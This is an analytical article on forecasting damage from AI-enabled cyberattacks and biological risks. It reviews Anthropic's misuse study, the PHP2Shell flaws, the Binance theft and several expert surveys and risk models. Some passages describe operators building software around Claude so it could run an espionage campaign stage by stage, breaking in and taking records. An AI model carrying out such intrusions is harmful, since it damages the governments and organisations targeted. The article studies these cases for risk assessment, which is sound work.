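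Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but their sample is too selective to establish it. It includes only accounts that Anthropic banned and knew enough about to classify the attackers' techniques, which probably favours long, elaborate operations over brief ones. The study also leaves out attackers who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model themselves, or weren't caught by Anthropic. It ends just before the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

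The study's main limitation for forecasting damage is that it records activity, not losses. Guru and colleagues deliberately add the three parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so someone who builds working malware can score highly even with no known victim. They note that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". This scoring makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but nobody can convert the 832 accounts into a number of successful attacks. Banning an account may stop the attack or only push the attacker to another model, and Anthropic would not necessarily know which.

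### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The study gave one attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, the maximum score of 100. Anthropic had disclosed this attacker's espionage campaign in November 2025. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign breached government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

Claude did most of the practical work. It surveyed targets, broke in, moved through internal systems and gathered tens of thousands of confidential records, deciding for itself what to examine next. People set the overall direction and ran the final step, copying the data to their own machine. The campaign therefore fell just short of the fully automated, end-to-end attack that the NCSC had judged unlikely by 2027.

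GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts with low risk scores used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions, a difference that an investigator who only counted techniques would have missed.

The campaign is good evidence that attackers will use an AI agent against serious targets and that the agent can succeed, but much weaker evidence about damage. RAND's forecasting question about AI-enabled attacks would have excluded the campaign as pure espionage, and Guru and colleagues do not estimate losses or how many people the operators would have needed without Claude. Spies broke into governments long before AI could help them, so the main benefit may have been to save labour. That still matters for a forecast, because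 a group that needs fewer people per target can attack more targets.

### The PHP flaws: a fear that came due in days

Amodei's warning about a botnet can't be checked until 2027, but a shorter-term fear about PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, could be checked in October 2026. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, turned two of the bugs into working attacks. PHP's maintainers spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October.

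The flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Many people, including the security journalist Whittaker, who later admitted expecting one, thought a wave of mass break-ins would follow.

Attackers certainly tried. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. By 23 October the operators of a Mirai botnet had joined in, but nobody had confirmed a successful break-in, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none either, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, had reported the day before. The first reports of success came in the following week, from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,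 but mass attacks remain elusive* and from Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. Together with CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), these reports give wildly different numbers, depending on what people counted:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks | Attempts | Millions | 22 October |
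| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | Attempts on its own sensors and decoys | More than 50,000 | 26 October |
| CrowdSec, a security company | Internet addresses making attempts | 1,187 | 26 October |
| Adel Karimi of Perplexity | Break-ins on decoy servers | 35 | 26 October |
| Dream, a security company | Firewalls broken into | 24 | 29 October |
| GreyNoise, a security company | Successful uses of the flaws | At least 6 | 29 October |

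A headline could accurately describe the same nine days as "millions of attacks" or "six successful attacks". Even the 35 break-ins are weak evidence about ordinary servers, because Karimi had set up the decoys in a way that made the attack easier. They prove, as Karimi pointed out, that the attack can work, but not that it works reliably.

The lack of mass break-ins is hard to interpret because fear of them changed the outcome. The largest hosts had the fixes early, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install them. Some Japanese banks took services offline. A person who gave mass break-ins an 80% chance on 21 October would get a poor Brier score of 0.64, but nobody can say how many servers attackers would have broken into if everyone had ignored the warnings.

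But patching can't be the whole explanation. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched, and attackers were not breaking into those in large numbers either. The flaws were hard to exploit, and an attack that worked on one configuration often failed on another. CrowdSec knew of no public exploit that worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr told SC Media UK that the entire industry had been spending its AI budgets on the problem for nearly a week. This is evidence that AI can't yet turn every published fix into a mass attack within hours, although Anthropic's test on Windows flaws suggested that it can often produce a working exploit that quickly.

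Dan Guido, chief executive of the security company Trail of Bits, said that by 25 October the company had a "production-grade" exploit that worked on standard installations. The company kept it private. The ability to attack ordinary servers therefore existed within days of the fixes, so a forecaster who asked only about that ability would have been right to worry. But as far as anyone knew, the people who had it were not criminals.

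Dream described a campaign in which a skilled group, suspected to be Chinese, identified about 19,000 firewalls connected to the internet, narrowed them down to 240 and broke into 24. (The headline of The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives the number as 25.) On 22 of the 24, the group only left itself a way back in. It concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and probably still had access to that organisation's internal network when Dream published its report. The breach is serious, but closer to traditional espionage than to the internet-wide disaster that people feared.

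Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The Hacker News therefore described the exploit as "AI-assisted". Greig's account does not establish how much the models contributed. Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel thought the attackers were a known Chinese group that specialises in firewalls, routers and similar devices. If so, they probably already had the skills this attack required.

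Another report was premature. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported that attackers had used the PHP flaws against a European government body, "with signs of agentic AI use". This was apparently the case that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, retracted on 25 October because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in through PHP. They may still have used AI. But an incident database that included the first report and missed the retraction would count an unconfirmed PHP attack.

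On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October", the industry's name for the month, was a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Hardly anyone would ask this if mass break-ins had followed in November, so they probably still hadn't happened after six weeks. "Hysteria" seems too harsh, though, because on 21 October nobody could be sure how hard the flaws would be to exploit, and even a 10% chance of mass break-ins justified installing the fixes. The risk isn't over either. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expected attackers to keep finding new ways to use the flaws for many months.

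### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. It was the largest loss from a single cyberattack since NotPetya, and many people immediately connected it with AI. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted the commentator Eric Schiffer, who saw the theft as a sign of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking". Binance did not publish its incident report until 3 November.

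According to the report recounted in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers worked patiently for five months, using mostly familiar methods. In June a Binance engineer downloaded a compromised programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, held several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, and then sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script that emptied five of Binance's wallets of one currency within four minutes, and then moved on to others.

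AI therefore played some part, but the AI tool belonged to Binance. Constantin describes it as one of several factors in the theft, along with a bad download, a fake employer and stolen passwords. The FBI blamed the theft on a North Korean hacking group, which North Korea denied, but that attribution doesn't establish how much AI helped. Neither Constantin nor Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, cites an investigator who says AI played a decisive part.

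Roberts accepts that there is no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, but he infers from its speed, and from how the thieves spread the money across thousands of wallets, that they were at least using AI to improve their methods. They may have been, but speed is poor evidence of it. An ordinary script can empty a wallet in minutes and send the contents to thousands of addresses, and the thieves had spent five months preparing theirs. Their fake interviews included a video call with a supposed chief executive. AI could have helped to stage the call, but an actor could also have played the part.

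Whether the theft counts as "AI-enabled" depends on the resolution criteria. Without new evidence, it would not count under a rule that requires AI to have carried out a key step of the attack, but it might under a rule as loose as RAND's. The size of the loss is also debatable. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3.45 billion. Stolen money is also still worth something to the thief, unlike a factory's lost production. These questions don't affect forecasts with a $10 billion threshold, but a forecast with a $1 billion threshold could be right or wrong depending on how one ambiguous sentence about an internal tool is read.

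### How common are "AI-powered" attacks?

Security professionals are generally more worried about what attackers are already doing than about a takeover of the internet. Wilson (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* that they see the pressing danger in states and criminals using AI to improve their existing methods, at a speed and scale the world is not prepared for. Robert Lee, head of the security firm Dragos (not the Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute who doubted Amodei's botnet scenario), told Wilson that the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but "worse than most people realise". He is one of many in the field who consider the AI companies' worst cases a distraction.

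Wilson's examples from 2026 include attacks on European supermarket freezers, the control systems of American water utilities, the FBI and Binance. They support the claim that cyberattacks are doing real harm, but, as the Binance case illustrates, they don't by themselves show how much of that harm is due to AI. In the week before the article, computer systems also crashed at Microsoft, JPMorgan, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. The article goes on to treat these outages as self-inflicted, but they added to what Wilson calls a sense of AI-induced chaos, since people who expect AI attacks can easily mistake an ordinary failure for one.

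The same expectation affects surveys. Companies sometimes ask security staff whether their organisation has faced an "AI-powered" attack in the past year. A large majority may well say yes, but the answer depends on what they count as AI-powered. Google's security researchers think it is safe to assume that every attacker now uses AI in some capacity (Woollacott, 2026, *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*). If they are right, "AI-powered attack" means the same as "attack", and the survey measures only how many organisations faced an attack of any kind.

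Even with a narrower definition, the survey result would be nearly useless as a base rate. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 fraudulent emails a year, and AI writes 1% of all such emails. The chance that the organisation receives at least one written by AI is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%, so almost every organisation could truthfully answer yes. A fiftyfold increase in AI's share, to 50%, would barely change the survey result, because it was already close to 100%.

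Respondents also have to guess whether an attack used AI. The recipient of a well-written fraudulent email cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and many of the companies in Bitkom's survey could not tell whether they had been attacked at all. News coverage can raise both the number of respondents who answer yes and the OECD's count of incidents and hazards.

A survey counts organisations, but a forecast of damage has to be based on events. A criminal who sends the same email to 10,000 companies could produce 10,000 positive answers without causing any loss. An attack on a software supplier could cost billions, yet the supplier would count as only one positive answer. A survey would be more useful if it covered only attacks that investigators had examined, and recorded what AI had done in each, how the investigators knew and how much the attack had cost.

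### What would show that AI made the difference

Finding AI tools on an attacker's computer is weak evidence that they mattered. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that an attack depended on AI, and then discover an AI coding agent on the attackers' server. If every attacker who depends on AI has such an agent, but so do 80% of those who don't, the discovery raises the probability only to about 24%:

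0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

If all attackers have one, the discovery doesn't raise the probability at all.

Records of what a model did are much better evidence. Anthropic could describe Claude's part in the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because it had the records, and OpenAI was in a similar position after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators can use such records to establish that a model chose the targets or carried out the intrusion. To establish that the attack would have failed without the model, they also need to know what the attackers could have done on their own.

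A group's history can help show whether AI made an attack possible. If people who had only ever sent fraudulent emails suddenly broke into a well-defended bank, AI would be a plausible explanation, but the same break-in by a state agency would not be surprising. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between attackers' technical skill and the rest of their risk score. This suggests that unskilled people are attempting dangerous things with Claude's help, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

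Investigators watching a victim's network could also see whether the attack stalls when an AI company bans the attacker's account. If it continues at the same pace, the attacker probably didn't need that company's model. But the attacker might have switched to another model, so this test is better for judging one company's product than AI as a whole.

For common attacks, the most convincing evidence of AI's effect would come from comparing how fast different kinds of attack increase. AI should help a great deal with exploiting newly fixed flaws and much less with logging in using passwords bought from other criminals. Suppose that over a year, break-ins through newly fixed flaws rose from 100 to 180, while break-ins with bought passwords rose from 100 to 120. The 20% rise in the second group would reflect causes that affect both kinds of attack, such as more criminals or weaker policing.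 Break-ins through newly fixed flaws would be 50% higher than the 120 expected from that trend. AI would be the obvious explanation, particularly if the increase followed the release of a capable open-weight model. The 50% estimate would be too low if AI also helped attackers who use passwords, and too high if newly fixed flaws had become more common for reasons unrelated to AI.

No such comparison is possible for a single $10 billion disaster. A forecast question about one should therefore ask what AI did in the attack, not whether the attack would have happened without it. Investigators can sometimes establish what AI did, but they may never find out. Roberts reports that the Binance thieves destroyed logs that held clues to how they had broken in. If attackers do the same and run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no AI company will have a record of what the model did.

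## Expert surveys and numerical risk models

Records and investigations describe attacks that have already happened. To estimate the chance of an AI-enabled disaster next year, forecasters also need the judgement of people who know the field, which researchers collect through expert elicitation.

### A survey about worms

Part of Halstead and Righetti's report on computer worms is based on a survey they ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts answered. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters answered again but only 4 experts did.

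Respondents read a 16-page briefing and then estimated the risk in two situations. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI has reached Halstead and Righetti's danger point, with a quarter of moderately skilled hackers able to write elite exploits. The model also has no safeguards, and anyone can download it.

In the first wave, respondents estimated the probability that at least one worm would do $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Assuming AI had reached the specified level, the median expert estimate was 41%, 3.5 times the baseline, and the median superforecaster estimate was 15%, three times the baseline. The baselines were therefore about 12% for experts and 5% for superforecasters, compared with the 6% a year that the historical record suggests.

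### What the 41% leaves out

A headline could easily report that experts see a 41% chance of a $10 billion worm, but that figure holds only if the condition does. To get an ordinary forecast, we also need the probability that the condition holds, which we can call q:

P = q × P(worm if the condition holds) + (1 − q) × P(worm otherwise)

If q is 0.3, which is purely an illustration, the experts' numbers give

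0.3 × 41% + 0.7 × 12% ≈ 21%

and the superforecasters' numbers give 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% = 8%. Other values of q give very different answers:

| q | From the experts' numbers | From the superforecasters' numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 8% |
| 1 | 41% | 15% |

The respondents would probably have chosen a low q for 2026. According to the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. (A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030.) A constant 11% chance each year gives about even odds after six years, so the experts' q for the first year was perhaps 0.1. Their answers then imply about a 15% chance of the worm, which is much closer to their baseline than to the headline figure.

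Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative, because both groups answered before Claude Mythos Preview showed how fast AI was improving at writing exploits. When Halstead and Righetti finished the report, they did not think AI had met the condition, since nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that such a release would meet the condition.

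A forecast for 2027 therefore needs a higher q than the respondents would have chosen for 2026. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, an open-weight model with the skills of April's Mythos Preview was due by about November 2026. It is unclear how much higher q should be, because nobody has run the study described in the condition. A model can write excellent exploits for Anthropic's researchers and still be much less useful to a moderately skilled hacker working alone.

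The formula is also only approximate here. The baseline assumes that AI stops improving, so it is probably too low for a year in which AI improves but falls short of the condition. But the condition holds from the first day of the year, whereas attackers would have only four months to use a model released in September.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no worm has done $10 billion in damage, but we can't use this to score either group. The higher figures apply only if AI reached the specified level, and the baselines apply only if AI stopped improving, which it did not.

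### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti also divided potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and calculated the expected damage from each class by multiplying three estimates. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would launch one if able to. Damage is what the worm would cost.

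Capability has two parts, writing an elite exploit and doing everything else a worm requires. For states such as North Korea and Iran, Halstead and Righetti's median estimates are 33% for the exploit, about 100% for the rest and 4% for willingness to attack. Multiplying these gives a 1.3% chance of an attack in a year.

To combine the classes, they multiply together the chances that each class does not attack and subtract the result from one. Adding the classes' probabilities instead would count some years twice, because two classes might attack in the same year. Applying this to the baseline medians from the second wave gives the following yearly chances of a major worm:

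| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and lone professionals | Under 0.1% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
| Teams of ten, such as criminal groups | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| Any of these | 4% | 38% | 26% |

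Multiplying the medians only approximates the full model, which Halstead and Righetti ran as a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each quantity from its range of uncertainty, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

Halstead and Righetti report that the three groups usually agree to within an order of magnitude, but that range is wide enough to include both 4% and 38%. The groups also disagree about the source of the danger. The median superforecaster gave a 90% chance that at least one criminal group or similar team would be willing to launch such a worm, the median expert said 60%, and Halstead and Righetti said 4%. Their reasoning is that criminal groups were probably able to release destructive worms between 1998 and 2008, but none is known to have released one expecting destruction on a national or global scale.

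The experts' 38% is hard to reconcile with the record. At that rate, there should have been between seven and eight major worms in sixteen years, but there were two. Most of the 38% comes from a 35% yearly chance that one of the most capable states would be willing to launch a worm. Those states almost certainly have the ability already, so if the 35% were right, one of them should have attacked about every two or three years, but NotPetya is the only case. Respondents may have taken "willing" to mean something weaker than "would actually do it".

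The model also handles large classes badly, because it combines the ability of one randomly chosen member with the willingness of at least one member of the whole class. Suppose 2% of a class of hackers can launch a worm, and there is a 99% chance that at least one hacker is willing. The model multiplies these to get a chance of about 2% that someone is both able and willing. But if willingness is spread randomly through the class, a 99% chance of at least one willing hacker means there are 4.6 on average, and the chance that at least one of them is also able is about 9%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better. The problem matters most for the scenario they care about, in which AI gives new abilities to a class that may have 10,000 to 100,000 members.

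In the model, AI at the specified level adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti leave out later worms because the first might prompt imitators or better defences.

Experts and superforecasters gave much higher answers when asked about the total damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026. The median expert's expected damage rose from about $15 billion in the baseline to $67 billion with the more capable AI, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti call the baseline figures implausible because they are more than ten times the historical average.

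Very small probabilities are part of the explanation. Respondents assigned probabilities to ranges of damage, and the median expert gave 0.095% to the range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. If a typical loss in that range is $3 trillion, the range alone adds nearly $3 billion a year to the expected damage, about four times the historical average. A respondent who wrote 0.01% instead would have added only $0.3 billion, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. However, Halstead and Righetti let respondents correct the totals calculated from their answers, and the figures above include those corrections.

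### Nine kinds of attack and some simulated experts

In December 2025, researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI published two papers that extend this approach to other cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps. Researchers choose representative scenarios, break each one into measurable factors, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each factor would change at a given score, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

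Their model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The worm model does not include the number of attackers explicitly. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises every factor by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $253 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert whose estimates of all four factors are 50% too high will estimate about five times the actual damage.

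For each factor, experts give a best guess and a range. They follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. Each expert first makes a private estimate. The group then discusses why their estimates differ, and everyone makes a second private estimate. The researchers combine these second estimates. The discussion can clear up misunderstandings, and the private second round makes it easier to disagree with a confident or senior colleague.

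*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, including ransomware and attacks on infrastructure. It estimates that the best AI of the time increased the risk in seven of them, with all four factors contributing to the increase. It found no general rule about whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more.

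Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for only one of the scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert then checked for implausible answers. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, often showed much less uplift. The simulated estimates also expressed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI.

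We can't tell from this comparison which group was right. But the simulated experts were most confident about the most capable AI, where the human experts disagreed most, and this is a reason to doubt the simulated experts' confidence. Copies of one language model may also give similar answers because they learned from the same text. If so, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

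Simulated experts are attractive for practical reasons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI risk models, describes eliciting judgments from human experts as often slow and costly, and few people know both AI and a particular field of risk. Some participants worried that nobody had shown simulated experts to be valid, but many wanted to test them as a substitute for human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's ratings.

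Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They publish them so that other experts can say which ones are wrong. A critic who thinks a scenario exaggerates the danger can dispute the number of attackers or the success rate, which is more useful than arguing about whether the risk is "significant". The methodology paper gives another reason for publishing numbers. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals barely change, its makers will have to revise it. That test could detect a tenfold increase, but loss records are too poor to reveal an increase of 20% or 30%.

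### A 21% chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest of these recent surveys, a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave an average probability of 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. With "pragmatic" measures, which the researchers left largely undefined, the average fell to 12%.

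The 21% figure covers five years. At a constant rate, that is equivalent to 4.6% over twelve months. The category also includes autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so cyberattacks account for only an unknown part of the 4.6%.

The definition of catastrophe is also broad. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these are not equivalent and that experts may have pictured different ones. Two experts could both answer 20% but disagree about the threat, with one expecting a very expensive cyberattack and the other a pandemic.

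The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what will happen might give each level 20%, which is almost exactly what the panel gave to a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave other risks lower figures, so they weren't necessarily guessing. But people tend to assign some probability to every level they are offered, which may help explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with the pragmatic measures. There may also have been a gap between levels. According to a footnote, "severe" financial losses stopped at $10 billion and catastrophic ones started at $100 billion, so a worm that caused $30 billion in losses would have no obvious level.

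The use of averages also affects the results. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the average is 13.5% but the median is 5%. Halstead and Righetti report medians, so a few very high estimates affect their results less. Neither measure is simply correct, because the worried minority may know something, but the difference makes the two surveys hard to compare.

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They say the results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. By that standard, a forecast of 2.1% over five years would agree with their 21%. Their results are better suited to ranking the risks, which is their stated purpose, although the top risks are nearly tied.

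### The yearly risk of a man-made epidemic

Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological attacks have no comparable database and must reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

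The increase of 1.2 percentage points would add 1,200 expected deaths a year even if an epidemic killed only 100,000 people. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a narrower risk, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, at 0.15% a year. If AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the risk would rise to 1.0%. The report estimates that this increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

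The experts also considered what would happen if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Their median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, these measures together would remove most of the added risk.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If we set q to 1 in the earlier formula, the forecast for 2028 becomes 1.5%.

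A later panel did not reach that conclusion. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people after AI had passed the virology test. The respondents' median forecast was still a 0.3% chance of an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. When they learned that AI had not significantly helped beginners in the laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2%.

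These were different people answering a slightly different question, so their answers don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. Still, the earlier experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the virology test could also help in a laboratory. If AI passes a test sooner than anyone expected, the test may have required less practical ability than people thought. Forecasts about worms could have the same problem. A model might meet the condition about elite exploits while hackers still struggled with the rest of the attack, and the tripled risk estimate would then be too high.

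Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast was 0.7%. Respondents therefore thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

### How far to trust the estimates

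The samples in the worm survey are tiny. Even if Halstead and Righetti had picked their four second-wave experts at random from the whole profession, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four answers fell on the same side of the profession's true median, leaving it outside their range. The answers also varied widely. Some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1–5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while others gave more than 50%. Halstead and Righetti call the survey a pilot and ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides. They also cite evidence that a group's median is usually more accurate than an individual's estimate. Taking the median helps with random errors, but it doesn't correct errors that the experts share, such as those from reading the same mistaken article, however large the group.

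The briefing could have created such a shared error. Halstead and Righetti left out their own probabilities and reasoning so that respondents would not anchor on them. But even without numbers, a briefing based on a report about elite exploits directs attention to elite exploits, and asking how much worse things would be with them encourages higher answers. Halstead and Righetti would now prefer to share the full report, including their estimates, because that would make it easier to find out why people disagreed. Respondents could answer before and after reading it, which would also show how much the report changed their answers.

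Some of the agreement between the groups is less impressive than it looks, because the three columns in the table above are not independent opinions. Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates roughly into line with the survey where the evidence about attackers' capabilities was ambiguous. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report.

Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were available and easy to reach, and they warn that this group may not represent the profession. People who find AI-enabled worms far-fetched are probably less likely to spend hours estimating their probability, even if paid $700. Some participants in the biology survey came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which presumably attract people who already take the danger seriously. Halstead and Righetti don't think selection is a problem for the superforecasters, whom they invited for their past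 accuracy, but those forecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions, not on rare disasters.

There is some evidence that superforecasters deserve more weight than experts. Before the laboratory trial ended, the median superforecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 16% of beginners would succeed with AI, and the median virologist predicted 40%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues caution that this is a single, somewhat noisy result. If it holds for cyberattacks, the superforecasters' 15% is a better guide than the experts' 41%.

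Both groups have also made two mistakes in opposite directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match the virologists, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. A forecast that contains both mistakes could be about right by accident, and correcting it only by making the dates earlier could make it less accurate.

A figure such as 0.3% or 41% looks more exact than these surveys and models can justify. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial answers about an outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Halstead and Righetti accept that readers may put too much weight on single numbers, so they publish wide intervals. They argue that the usual alternative is intuition, which has the same biases but makes them harder to see. This is a good reason to publish numerical estimates, but it doesn't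 justify quoting a median without its range.

The relative increase in the worm survey may be more useful than the probabilities. Experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of nearly three about how likely a $10 billion worm was, but both thought the specified AI would multiply the risk by about three. They may also have agreed because "about three times" is a natural guess when people don't know the answer. A forecaster can apply this ratio to a starting estimate from the historical record. With q again at 0.3, the overall risk rises by a factor of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7, or 1.6. A starting estimate of 6% a year becomes about 10%, while 2% and 15%, which are also compatible with the record, become about 3% and 24%.

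## Dated predictions of cyber disaster and how they turned out

The recent surveys mostly covered risks that still lie ahead. The dates given in many older predictions of cyber disaster have passed, so we can compare those predictions with what happened.

In July 2017 the security company Cylance surveyed 100 people at Black Hat, a large security conference in the United States. *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (Cylance, 2017) reports that 62 of them saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for attacks. This result appears under a heading about the next twelve months.

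The claim changed as people repeated it. Cylance's own subtitle changed "could be used" to "will be used". TelecomTV's *"Weaponised AI" will be used to carry out cyber attacks* described AI as "a primary means" of attack, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* reported that most respondents expected AI attacks on themselves. Straub, in *Artificial intelligence cyber attacks are coming*, wrote that the 62 thought the "first AI-enhanced cyberattack" could come within a year.

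These versions have different outcomes. A criminal who used machine learning to solve the picture puzzles that keep bots off websites would have satisfied the weakest version, perhaps even before the poll. AI almost certainly did not become a primary means of attack by August 2018, years before chatbots could write attack code. Nobody can score the prediction because Cylance published no criterion for judging it.

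The 62% is the share of respondents who saw a "high possibility," so it isn't a probability either. The average forecast could have been 74%, if those respondents put the chance at 95% and the rest put it at 40%, or 13%, if they considered 20% a "high possibility" and the rest said 1%. Cylance sold AI-based protection, as Infosecurity Magazine pointed out, so it had no reason to prefer a more cautious question.

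### Polls with longer horizons

Black Hat's *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat* (2017), a larger survey from the same summer, reports that 60% of 580 security professionals expected a successful attack on US critical infrastructure within two years, though only 20% agreed strongly. The survey didn't define "successful", which could mean breaking into a power company or cutting power to its customers.

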